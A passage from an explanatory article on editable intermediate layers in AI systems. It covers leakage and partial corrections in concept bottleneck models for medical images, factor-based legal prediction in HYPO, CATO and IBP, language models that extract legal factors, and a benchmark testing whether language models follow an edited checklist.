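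Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They compare how much the predicted concept reveals about the outcome with how much the true concept does, and divide by H(y), the total uncertainty about the outcome:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

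CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. If a large set of photographs like the two above is half melanomas and half moles, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit. Every border is irregular, so the true concept gives no information about the diagnosis, and I(c, y) = 0. The predicted score determines the diagnosis completely, so I(ĉ, y) = 1 bit. The leakage score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. A second measure, interconcept leakage, makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts to detect when the score for one concept carries extra information about another.

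A model can score perfectly on ordinary accuracy measures and still fail when its concepts are corrected. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-drawn shapes, and both predicted every concept and outcome correctly. When the researchers set all the concepts to their true values, one model stayed perfect, while the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The only difference in training was the parameter λ, which was 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second.

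A low λ is one of four causes of leakage they identify. Another is a score that can hold more information than the concept needs. "Irregular border" is either true or false, but a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and g can encode other information in those values. Raw scores without a maximum leaked more than probabilities, even at a high λ. A third cause is an f that is too simple. If the outcome depends on a combination of two concepts and f can only add, g may learn to encode the combination in the concept scores.

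An incomplete list of concepts seems to be the cause of leakage that is hardest to avoid in medicine. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. If the image contains any hint of spread, g may learn to encode it in the tumour grade. A pathologist who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses. Parisini and colleagues found that removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

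Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by training f independently and rounding each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. In the border example, both lesions would then get a 1. Corrections would be safe, but f could no longer distinguish the melanoma from the mole.

The leakage scores predict fairly well which models will respond badly to correction, but less well on medical images. The correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost after full correction was between 0.54 and 0.84 on artificial data, 0.72 on bird photographs and 0.49 on skin lesions, the only medical dataset tested. A correlation of 0.49 means that CTL accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy loss.

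### Why so much of the evidence is about birds

Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020. The most common was CUB, a set of 11,788 bird photographs, which 72 of the papers used. The most popular medical dataset, of skin conditions, appeared in 15, and the knee X-rays in six. Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, since someone has to judge every concept in every image, and CUB already had labels for attributes bird-watchers use, such as wing colour.

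Results on the bird images probably overstate how much a full set of corrections would achieve in a clinic. Koh and colleagues cleaned the bird labels by majority vote, so every bird of a species has the same values for all 112 attributes, and many later papers use their version. A full set of true concepts then identifies the species almost perfectly. Medical findings identify a disease less reliably, because they can differ widely among patients with the same disease and be the same in patients with different diseases. The research below on useful leakage, partial corrections and wrong labels uses no medical images, only birds, other everyday images or artificial data.

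### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be less accurate than it could be. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks few people would accept that loss for a more interpretable model.

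He proposes instead to store the leaked information separately. In the border example, g could score both borders at 1.0 and put anything else it detected into a separate number z, say 0.9 for the melanoma and 0.2 for the mole. Then f can use z to tell them apart, and a dermatologist who sets the mole's border to 1.0 does not erase that information. Models with extra numbers of this kind are called hybrid models.

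Even with a separate z, f may learn to rely on z and ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a term to the training loss: the outcome error when every concept is set to its true value and z is left unchanged. This trains f to make good use of true concept values.

He tested the idea on birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model with 500 extra numbers and the added loss term identified 73.3%, predicted the concepts about equally well, and improved when he corrected them. Without the added term, corrections had little effect on the large hybrid model. He found similar patterns on photographs of animals, everyday objects and scenes.

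A doctor can read and correct the 22 concepts but not the 500 numbers in z, which may keep a wrong diagnosis in place even after she has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts would explain no more and make more mistakes. He also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.3 of the five with the leak-free model, about as many as two leak-free models shared with each other.

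That comparison is reassuring about how the hybrid model uses its concepts, but we can learn little from it about the combined effect of 500 small weights. These weights must matter a great deal, because they are the main difference between the models that scored 48% and 73%. The hybrid model is clearly better under London's proposal to judge medical systems by their proven accuracy. But a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis from the listed findings might reasonably prefer the weaker model, or ideally one with a longer list of findings.

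Parisini and colleagues take the stricter view and criticise *concept embedding models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022. These models represent each concept with two long lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction switches between them. Because g computes both lists from the image, they can contain almost any information from it. In tests on bird images, such models were about as accurate after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts, so most of the information f used can't have come from the concepts' meanings. Parisini and colleagues consider these models poorly suited to high-risk uses, even though the models often respond well to corrections.

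### Correcting only some of the concepts

Most of the experiments so far corrected every concept, but a busy doctor will correct only one or two. Stopping early can do harm even with a simple points score. Suppose the software filling in the Wells checklist correctly records a patient's fast heart rate, but also records a recent surgery that didn't happen and misses an earlier clot. Each item is worth 1.5 points, so the two mistakes cancel out and the total of 3.0 is right. If the doctor adds the clot but doesn't remove the surgery, the total rises to 4.5 and the software recommends an unnecessary CT scan.

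Bad luck of this kind can affect individual patients under any rule. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study something worse, which is a set of true corrections that raises the *average* loss across all images. If S is the set of corrected concepts, they define its harm as

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

where R_S is the average loss after correcting S, and R_∅ is the average loss with no corrections. A positive value means that users would have done better to leave the model alone.

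They trained hybrid models to identify bird species, each using 50 of 312 concepts, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, the average loss was lower after all 50 corrections than before the first. But in 91% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at least once. The corrections did more harm when the 50 concepts left out more of the information needed to identify the species.

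This seems to happen because f learns to interpret the concepts and z together, including g's typical mistakes. Suppose g often misses an irregular border in very dark melanomas. Then f may learn that "no irregular border" combined with a z that means "very dark" indicates melanoma. When a dermatologist corrects the border, f receives a combination that was rare or absent in its training data, and its answer can be wrong. Correcting one of two closely related concepts can cause the same problem even in a model without z.

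Verghese and colleagues add a further loss term to discourage this. During training, it picks a random set of corrected concepts S and one more concept i, and penalises the model if correcting i increases the loss ℓ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful point fell from 91% to 51%, and the worst average harm along an order fell by 93%. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78%. The training used random orders, so a doctor who always starts with the most alarming finding might get different results.

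Verghese and colleagues also prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage, and correcting it can still do unlimited harm. The conditions are that z contains all the information about the outcome that the concepts lack, and that the information about each concept sits in the number that a correction overwrites. The proof does little to refute Espinosa Zarlenga, who had already written that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee good corrections, since f matters too, and who co-wrote the new paper. Both papers conclude that developers have to train f for correction, but the later one shows that training it only for *complete* correction is not enough.

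### Wrong labels in the training data

So far, the "true" concepts have been the values recorded in the dataset, but experts make mistakes and disagree. In Koh and colleagues' knee data, most concept values came from a single radiologist, and Skirzyński and colleagues could not check how many were wrong.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping a random share of the bird concepts before training. They then corrected every concept at test time.

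| Share of training labels flipped | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 53.1% |

The model with clean labels scored 74.3% without any corrections. At 40% noise, a user who corrected all 112 concepts would still get worse results than that. By the debugging test above, the errors that remain can't come from g, because f received perfect concepts. Park and colleagues found the damage in f's weights. For one species of sparrow, a grey back had been among the most useful clues, but at 40% noise f gave it almost no weight.

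A noise level of 40% is extreme, since flipping half of the labels would make them useless. At 10% or 20%, full correction restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. But without corrections, even 10% noise lowered the model's accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, and at 20% it identified only 50.3% of the birds. Real mistakes are also unlikely to be random. If radiologists consistently miss small bone spurs, g will learn to miss them too, and a radiologist with the same habit won't correct it.

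The damage to g was concentrated in about a quarter of the concepts. At 40% noise, the model got these right only 40% of the time, compared with 99% for the rest. The damaged concepts included the most informative ones for almost every species. Park and colleagues reduced the damage slightly with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameter values where small changes hardly affect the loss. At 20% noise, it raised accuracy without corrections from 50.3% to 54.2%, a much smaller gain than they got from choosing the right concepts to correct.

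### Choosing what to correct and passing it on

One strategy is to correct the most uncertain concepts, those to which g assigns probabilities closest to 0.5. In Park and colleagues' model with 20% noise, correcting five randomly chosen concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five most uncertain raised it to 71.2%. After ten corrections, accuracy was 62.1% with random selection and 82.0% with selection by uncertainty. At 40% noise, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 10.7%, because f itself was badly damaged.

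Leakage could cause this method to lead doctors to wrong diagnoses. In the border example, the mole's score of 0.7 looks less certain than the melanoma's 0.9, so the software would prompt the dermatologist to check the mole first. But correcting the mole's score produces a wrong diagnosis, even when the correction is true. Developers should therefore measure leakage before they use uncertainty to direct a doctor's attention.

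Another way is to pick the concepts that could change the decision. In the first Wells example, the total was 4.5 and the cut-off was 4. Adding points could not change the recommendation, but removing any of the three ticked items would. A doctor who had time to check only a few items should check those three. Skirzyński and colleagues use a similar rule in their benchmarks and limit how many concepts a person may correct. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) chooses concepts by combining their uncertainty, their influence on the outcome and the cost of finding out their true values. The method was tested on chest and knee X-rays as well as images of birds, and it did better than Koh and colleagues' fixed order.

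A correction can also do more work if the software applies it elsewhere. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, store past corrections and reuse them on similar images. Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, pass a correction on to related concepts in the same image. Their model learns which concepts tend to occur together and, when a user corrects some of them, updates the rest:

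$$\mu_{\text{rest}}' = \mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(v_S - \mu_S)$$

Here μ holds the predicted raw scores, v_S holds the user's values for the corrected concepts S, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores. Suppose a knee model predicts a raw score of −0.5 for bone spurs (a probability of 38%) and −0.4 for joint narrowing (40%). Each score has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. A radiologist sees a spur, and the software sets its score to 2, which is 2.5 higher than predicted. The score for narrowing therefore rises by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, to 1.6. This raises the probability of narrowing to 83%, although the radiologist corrected only the spur.

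Updating related concepts after a correction saves time when they were wrong too, and it should make the unusual combinations that cause partial harm less common. But some patients have bone spurs without joint space narrowing. If the radiologist had already checked the joint space and agreed with the model that it was normal, the update would overrule her without her noticing. To prevent that, the software has to record the findings she confirms as well as those she changes, and keep both fixed when it updates the rest.

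## Legal factors as an editable layer

Researchers in AI and law were building editable layers decades before concept bottleneck models. In the late 1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed HYPO, a program that argues about American trade-secret disputes by comparing them with decided cases. Raw facts are a poor basis for such comparisons. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* mentions a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to a car, because all of them were dangerous but did not look dangerous.

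HYPO therefore described each case by 13 *dimensions*, which are legally relevant aspects such as how many outsiders the plaintiff told. A typical dimension ranges from strongly favouring the plaintiff to strongly favouring the defendant. CATO, which Ashley later built with Vincent Aleven to teach law students, replaced the dimensions with its 26 factors, each either present or absent. Most of this section needs only five of them.

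| Factor | Favours | Issue it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee | Plaintiff | Improper means |
| The plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Secrecy |
| The plaintiff took no security measures | Defendant | Secrecy |
| The plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | Defendant | Secrecy |
| Others could learn the information by reverse engineering | Defendant | Value |

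The plaintiff must show that the information was valuable, that the plaintiff made efforts to keep it secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it by improper means or by breaching a confidence. Factors connect the facts to these issues. In an example from Zhang and Ashley, a company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. An analyst would record that as "no security measures", which counts against the company on secrecy.

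### Arguing about a bribed employee

*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) discusses an invented dispute called *Bribed*. The precedents are two other invented cases and a real one from 1987, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
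| *Bribed* (new) | Bribery, security measures | Disclosure to outsiders, reverse-engineerable | ? |
| *Deceived* | Deception, security measures | Disclosure to outsiders, available elsewhere | Plaintiff |
| *NoMeasures* | Bribery | Disclosure to outsiders, available elsewhere | Defendant |
| *Mason* | Security measures, unique product, defendant knew the information was confidential | Disclosure in negotiations, reverse-engineerable | Plaintiff |

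In HYPO, one precedent is closer to a new case than another only if it shares every factor the other shares with that case, plus at least one more. The new case, *Bribed*, shares security measures and disclosure to outsiders with *Deceived*, and bribery and disclosure to outsiders with *NoMeasures*. Neither set of shared factors contains the other, so the two precedents, which had opposite winners, are equally close.

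HYPO and CATO both build an argument in three turns. In *Bribed*, the plaintiff first cites *Deceived*. The defendant replies with *NoMeasures* and distinguishes *Deceived* because nobody deceived anyone in *Bribed* and others could reverse-engineer the information. The plaintiff answers that bribery is as improper as deception, and that the plaintiff in *Deceived* won despite a similar weakness, since the information there was available elsewhere. The plaintiff also distinguishes *NoMeasures* because the plaintiff in that case, unlike the one in *Bribed*, had taken no security measures that counted in its favour.

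Suppose a lawyer reads the evidence, decides that the plaintiff's security measures were too slight to count, and deletes that factor. *Bribed* now shares only disclosure to outsiders with *Deceived*, but it still shares both bribery and disclosure with *NoMeasures*. *NoMeasures* becomes the closer precedent, and the plaintiff loses its answer to it. The plaintiff could still cite *Mason*, where reverse engineering was possible and the plaintiff won, but the defendant would reply that Mason had taken security measures.

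### Predicting the winner

Neither program was designed to pick a winner. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley added that step in 2003 with issue-based prediction (IBP), which predicts each issue separately and then combines the results by a fixed rule:

$$\text{plaintiff wins} = V \wedge S \wedge \big(I \vee (R \wedge U)\big)$$

V means that the information was valuable, S that the plaintiff kept it secret, I that the defendant used improper means, R that the parties had a confidential relationship, and U that the defendant used the information. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

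*Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, a guide to an open-source version of IBP, explains how the program decides each issue. If no factor bears on value or secrecy, the plaintiff wins that issue by default. If all the relevant factors favour one side, that side wins the issue. If they conflict, the program looks for precedents that contain all of them. If the same side won all of those precedents, it wins the issue. If the precedents are split, the defendant wins the issue, unless an especially strong "knock-out" factor in the new case is missing from every precedent that the defendant won. If no precedent contains all the factors, the program drops one of the plaintiff's factors at a time and searches again. If that also fails, it makes no prediction.

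The table below applies these rules to *Bribed*, using only the other three cases as precedents. Following Bench-Capon, it counts security measures towards both value and secrecy.

| Issue | Before the edit | After deleting "security measures" |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Security measures against reverse-engineerable: plaintiff, following *Mason* | Only reverse-engineerable: defendant |
| Secrecy | Security measures against disclosure to outsiders: plaintiff, following *Deceived* | Only disclosure to outsiders: defendant |
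| Improper means | Only bribery: plaintiff | Only bribery: plaintiff |
| **Whole claim** | **Plaintiff** | **Defendant** |

The bribery still counts as improper means, but the information no longer qualifies as a trade secret, so the plaintiff loses. A lawyer can trace the change to one deleted factor and two issues.

The result depends on which issues an expert has linked to each factor, and, as with the Wells score, an unchanged result can be the right response to an edit. In Brüninghaus and Ashley's own scheme, security measures bear only on secrecy. Nothing would then oppose reverse engineering on the issue of value, so the defendant would have won even before the edit, and deleting the factor would change nothing. The original IBP also had "weak" factors, which could not raise an issue by themselves. If disclosure to outsiders and reverse engineering were both weak, the plaintiff would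 win value and secrecy by default after the edit, and the prediction would again stay the same.

The lawyer also has to decide what removing the factor means. Unticking an item on the Wells checklist marks it as false. In CATO, deleting "security measures" means only that the plaintiff gets no credit for them, and "no security measures" is a separate factor that helps the defendant. Suppose *Bribed* involved no disclosure to outsiders and no possibility of reverse engineering. If the lawyer deleted "security measures", no factor would bear on value or secrecy, and the plaintiff would win by default. If she replaced it with "no security measures", the defendant would win. Software for editing factors should therefore offer both choices.

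### How well the method predicts

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on 186 published cases, predicting each one from all the others. *Evaluating an Approach to Reasoning with Cases Using Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2015) reports that IBP got 170 right and 15 wrong and made no prediction in one, an accuracy of 91.4%. Naive Bayes, a standard statistical method, scored 86.5%. IBP's fixed rule scored 72.6% without the precedents, so comparing cases improved accuracy substantially.

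The 91.4% is the decision rule's accuracy when it is given the right factors. Analysts had assigned those factors by reading courts' published opinions, in which judges explain which facts mattered and why. A lawyer with a new dispute has no such opinion to read. A companion program, SMILE, tried to find the factors automatically in short case summaries. When the decision rule used SMILE's factors, accuracy was much closer to 70%, according to Bench-Capon's survey.

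Because the rule is explicit, researchers can also debug it. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues wrote CATO's knowledge as an ordered set of rules and ran them on 32 cases. The first version got 25 right. The plaintiff had won all seven of the cases it got wrong, and five of those involved information that others could reverse-engineer. In the program, that factor defeated the claim regardless of any factors on the plaintiff's side. If a lawyer had added a missing security measure to one of these five cases, the program's result would not have changed, because the fault lay in C. Bench-Capon's survey lists a refined version that got 31 of the 32 right, though the researchers had found the problems by studying those same cases.

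Some edits have a predictable effect even when nobody can say exactly how a court would weigh the factors. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) starts from the idea that a plaintiff who won a case should still win after someone removes a factor that favoured the defendant. This is a useful test for any system that takes factors as input, including a neural network.

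Even in IBP, a true correction in the plaintiff's favour can hurt the plaintiff. Suppose the defendant knew that the information was confidential, but the plaintiff had disclosed it in negotiations and had also waived confidentiality. One precedent contains all three factors, and the plaintiff won it. Another contains only the first two, and the defendant won. Only the first precedent matches all three factors in the new case, so the plaintiff wins the issue of confidentiality. If a lawyer then corrects the record because there was no waiver, both precedents match the remaining two factors, the results are split and the defendant wins the issue. This happens because IBP ignores factors linked to other issues, and those factors may explain why the two precedents came out differently.

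### Language models that find the factors

Lawyers take a long time to write a list of factors because they have to read hundreds of opinions. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) tried to automate part of this work for a different legal question, namely whether a police officer had reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking when detaining a motorist.

The researchers gave two language models a definition of a legal factor and one example from trade-secret law, then asked them to list factors from the courts' analysis in 50 opinions, ten at a time. The lists were rough and repetitive, so a person who was new to this area of law merged and rewrote the entries. In a fully automatic version, a language model did the rewriting. Language models then marked which factors appeared in each opinion, and two statistical methods used the marks to predict the court's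 decision.

The scores below are Matthews correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Courts had found reasonable suspicion in 71% of the cases, so a program that always predicted it would be right 71% of the time and score 0. Each row gives the higher score of the two statistical methods.

| Who wrote the list | Who marked the factors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Expert | 0.66 |
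| Experts | Llama 3 | 0.61 |
| Experts | GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Language model and a person | Llama 3 | 0.56 |
| Language model and a person | GPT-4o | 0.31 |
| Language model alone | Llama 3 | 0.24 |
| Language model alone | GPT-4o | 0.36 |

The best semi-automatic result, 0.56, is not far below the experts' 0.66. The test set had only about 35 opinions, a fifth of the 174, so small differences mean little. The person's help made a clear difference only when Llama 3 marked the factors. The choice of model for marking factors seems to matter about as much as who wrote the list.

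Every version of the new lists included factors with no legal bearing on the question. One was the officer's training and experience, which courts mention constantly. It can make an officer's testimony more believable, but a judge is not allowed to count it against the driver. If a predictor has learned to use this factor, a lawyer could change the predicted outcome by editing it, even though it should not matter. A legal expert has to remove such factors from the list before anyone relies on edits.

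Llama also generated a candidate factor that the experts had missed, "use of disguise or deception". Gray and colleagues traced it to a Pennsylvania case about boxes wrapped in Christmas paper. They think it could be a new factor or a special case of "suspicious luggage", depending on whether other judges have used it.

A language model can also take over the comparison of cases, though with less success so far. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested six models on 253 artificial pairs of cases with four factors each. The hardest task was to list every *significant* distinction, a difference between the cases that one side can emphasise and the other cannot explain away. In *Bribed*, the lack of deception is not significant, because bribery takes its place. The models had CATO's diagram of how the factors relate, yet they got the list exactly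 right only 11% to 34% of the time. They also wrote longer reasoning when they were wrong.

The scoring was strict, since one missing item made the whole answer wrong. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well over a year old, and newer ones may do much better. But Zhang and colleagues produced the correct answers with a short program that applied their definitions. A developer who wants edits to have reliable effects can use such a program for the comparison and a language model only for the reading.

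### Factors inside a language model

Language models may already represent these factors internally when they read about a dispute, even if they never write them down. If so, a developer might be able to edit a factor inside the model. Zhang and Ashley looked for all 26 CATO factors in three small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

They had a language model write thousands of short passages, most of them built around a single factor. For each factor, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from a model's internal activations. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a passage with the factor higher than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. At the best layer, the classifiers reached at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

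Zhang and Ashley then used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A single well-chosen feature gave an AUC between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the factor and the model, while five randomly chosen features together averaged only 0.53 to 0.58.

But a word-frequency classifier, which used no language model, also did almost perfectly. The passages about security measures probably use words such as "password" and "restricted", and counting words is enough to sort them. So the activations may reflect a passage's wording rather than its legal meaning. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing passages that keep the wording but change the legal meaning, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. The word-frequency classifier would still report a factor that a lawyer would say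 is absent.

Even a perfect result on such passages would show only that the information is present in the model. A model could represent "security measures" clearly and still predict the winner from something else, which would be another case of bypass. To find out, researchers would have to suppress or amplify the feature and see whether the prediction changes, an experiment Zhang and Ashley leave for later work.

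Their results also suggest that such edits could be imprecise. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best indicator of two factors: that others *could* reverse-engineer the information, and that the defendant *did*. In IBP, the first factor bears on whether the information was valuable, and the second on whether the defendant used it and by what means. Suppressing the feature to correct one factor might also remove the other.

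### When a correction is itself a legal argument

The doctor in the Wells example could look up the date of the operation. Whether a plaintiff "took security measures" is harder to settle, because it depends on how much effort is enough. HYPO ranked security measures on an eight-point scale, from minimal precautions to nondisclosure agreements with employees. CATO's analysts had to decide where on that scale the factor begins to apply, and everyone who uses their list relies on that decision. *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp.* (1979) depended largely on whether the plaintiff's measures were adequate. A lawyer who deleted the factor in that case would be taking the defendant's side on the main question.

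Editing is still useful in such a dispute because the lawyer can run the prediction with and without the contested factor. If the predicted winner is the same, she can spend her time on something else.

*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) explains that factors have no fixed weights, so which set is stronger in a conflict depends on the preferences courts have revealed in past decisions. Programmers can sometimes turn a statute directly into code, but a precedent provides only one comparison. In *Mason*, the plaintiff's three factors outweighed the defendant's two. Read strictly, *Mason* controls only later cases that are at least as strong for the plaintiff, and *Bribed* is weaker because it lacks the unique product and the defendant's knowledge. Bench-Capon reads *Mason* more broadly, though another lawyer could reasonably disagree. Because the judges did not mention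 the product's uniqueness when they explained why the recipe could be a secret, he concludes that security measures alone outweighed the possibility of reverse engineering.

Precedents can never cover every comparison between the plaintiff's factors and the defendant's. CATO had 148 cases, but with 13 factors on each side, there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible sets per side and about 67 million pairs of sets.

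One extra precedent can therefore change what an edit does. Bench-Capon's list of real cases includes *Sandlin v. Johnson* (1945), which the defendant won despite the plaintiff's security measures. His analysis, which he offers only as an illustration, is that the case also involved disclosure to outsiders and reverse engineering. Adding it to the three precedents above splits the results on value and secrecy, so IBP predicts that the defendant wins *Bribed* even before the edit. A lawyer would object that *Sandlin* involved no bribery. IBP could take that into account only if an expert had made bribery a knock-out factor, but the only knock-out factors in the open-source trade-secret database are disclosure in a public forum and a complete lack of security measures.

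A list made for one area of law is also of little use in another. The experts' list for drug stops has entries such as "masking agent" and "refused consent", which don't apply to trade-secret cases, so Gray and colleagues could use CATO's idea of a factor but none of its content. Some areas may not support a list. *Issue-Based Prediction Basics* recommends the method for questions that courts decide often and on similar facts, such as whether someone is an employee or a contractor. It advises against the method for newer questions, such as how the rules of evidence apply to blockchain contracts, because too few cases have been decided to compare.

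## Testing whether language models follow an edited checklist

IBP predicts from the factors alone, so deleting one changes the prediction whenever the rules give a different result without it. A language model that fills in a checklist and then writes a verdict is usually a mixed system, meaning its verdict can depend on the original text as well as the checklist.

A language model writes its decision one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Somov and colleagues express the probability of the whole decision as

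$$p(Y \mid X, M) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid X, M, y_{<t})$$

Each token y_t depends on the input X, the checklist M and the tokens before it, but nothing in the formula forces the model to use M. Somov and colleagues tested how much models rely on it by editing the intermediate structures of twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models ranged from 1.7 billion parameters to 235 billion (Qwen3-235B).

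### Tasks where every edit has one right answer

A chain of thought often states the same fact several times or includes a correction partway through. If editing one sentence doesn't change the answer, the model may have used another sentence. Somov and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing four benchmarks in which a fixed rule turns a structured intermediate step, M, into the final answer, Y.

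| Benchmark | Input | Intermediate structure | Decision rule | Typical edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A student's chemistry answer | Six to eight true-or-false grading items | Count the true items | Flip an item |
| AVeriTeC | A factual claim with evidence | One to seven yes-or-no questions | Support or refute the claim according to the answers | Flip an answer |
| TabFact | A statement and a table | A formal query that checks the statement | Run the query | Swap a column or an operator |
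| CRUXEval | A short Python function and its input | The value of each variable at each line | Work out what the function returns | Change a value |

RiceChem is the closest of the four to the Wells score because its rule is the same kind of sum, with every item worth one point.

The model first reads the task and writes both M and Y. The researchers then compare its M with the benchmark's reference version. If M is wrong, they replace it with the reference version (a correction edit). If M is right, they change it so that the rule gives a different decision (a counterfactual edit).

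They then show the model the same task again, but write the beginning of its reply themselves. This beginning contains the edited checklist and ends with the words "Final grade", so the model only has to add the number and has no chance to question the checklist or fill it in again.

### Grading two chemistry students

One RiceChem question gives the energies needed to remove the third, fourth and fifth electrons from silicon as 3,231, 4,356 and 16,091 kJ/mol. Students have to explain why the energies rise and why the last one is so much larger.

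The first student answers well. Qwen-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, marks seven of the eight checklist items true and gives a grade of 7. The eighth item should be false because it is for a partial explanation of something the student explained fully. This checklist matches the reference version, so the researchers make a counterfactual edit by changing "correctly explains relationship of potential energy to ionization energy" from true to false. The student's answer stays the same, but only six items are now true, so the correct grade is 6, which is the grade the model gives.

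An answer of 7 would probably have meant that the model ignored the edit, while an answer of 5 might have meant that it read the edited checklist but miscounted. Both answers count as failures in the test.

The second student's answer is weaker. The model marks four items true but gives a grade of 6, which doesn't fit its own checklist. The reference checklist has only two true items, and when the researchers insert it, the model gives a grade of 2.

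In one example from CRUXEval, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives an intermediate value of 4 and a final answer of 8. The researchers change the 4 to a 7, so the correct answer becomes 14. A model that bypassed the edited value would work through the code from the original input and still answer 8.

### Measuring the gap

The paper's first measure, F_ID, is self-consistency, the share of cases in which the model's decision fits its own unedited structure. The second, F_OOD, is the same share after the edit, and F_Strong is the share of cases that pass both checks:

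$$F_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[C(m_i^{*})=y_i^{*}\right]$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[C(m_i)=y_i \;\wedge\; C(m_i^{*})=y_i^{*}\right]$$

Here m* is the edited structure and y* is the decision the model makes with it. ID and OOD stand for "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". The gap, Δ = F_ID − F_Strong, is the share of cases in which the decision fitted the structure before the edit but not after.

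The table applies these measures to the two students, plus an imagined case in which the model ignores the first student's edit.

| Case | Before the edit | After the edit | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 7 true items, grade 7 | 6 true items, grade 6 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| First student, edit ignored | 7 true items, grade 7 | 6 true items, grade 7 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
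| Second student | 4 true items, grade 6 | 2 true items, grade 2 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

If these were the only three cases, F_ID and F_OOD would both be 2/3, F_Strong would be 1/3, and the gap would be 1/3. The equal F_ID and F_OOD scores would suggest that the edits did no harm, but the gap shows that the model ignored one of them.

But F_Strong counts the second student's case as a failure, even though the correction succeeded, because the model's first grade didn't fit its first checklist. A doctor who had just corrected a checklist would care only about the new decision. F_OOD is closer to what she needs, although it mixes corrections with counterfactual edits.

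### Results on the four benchmarks

Averaged over all twelve models, the gap was 18 percentage points on RiceChem, 24 on AVeriTeC and 24 on CRUXEval. (The paper's summary gives a range of 18 to 23 for these three because it leaves out Qwen3-235B.) The gap on TabFact was only 7 points, mainly because the models' decisions rarely fitted their own queries to begin with. Qwen-3 8B's decisions did so in 28% of cases, which left little room for a drop. Llama-3.2 3B scored zero on every TabFact measure, so its gap was also zero.

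The averages hide a large difference between tasks. This table gives F_ID, then F_OOD, for four models from the same family.

| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.44 → 0.26 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.26 → 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.92 → 0.74 | 0.84 → 0.78 | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.63 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.35 |
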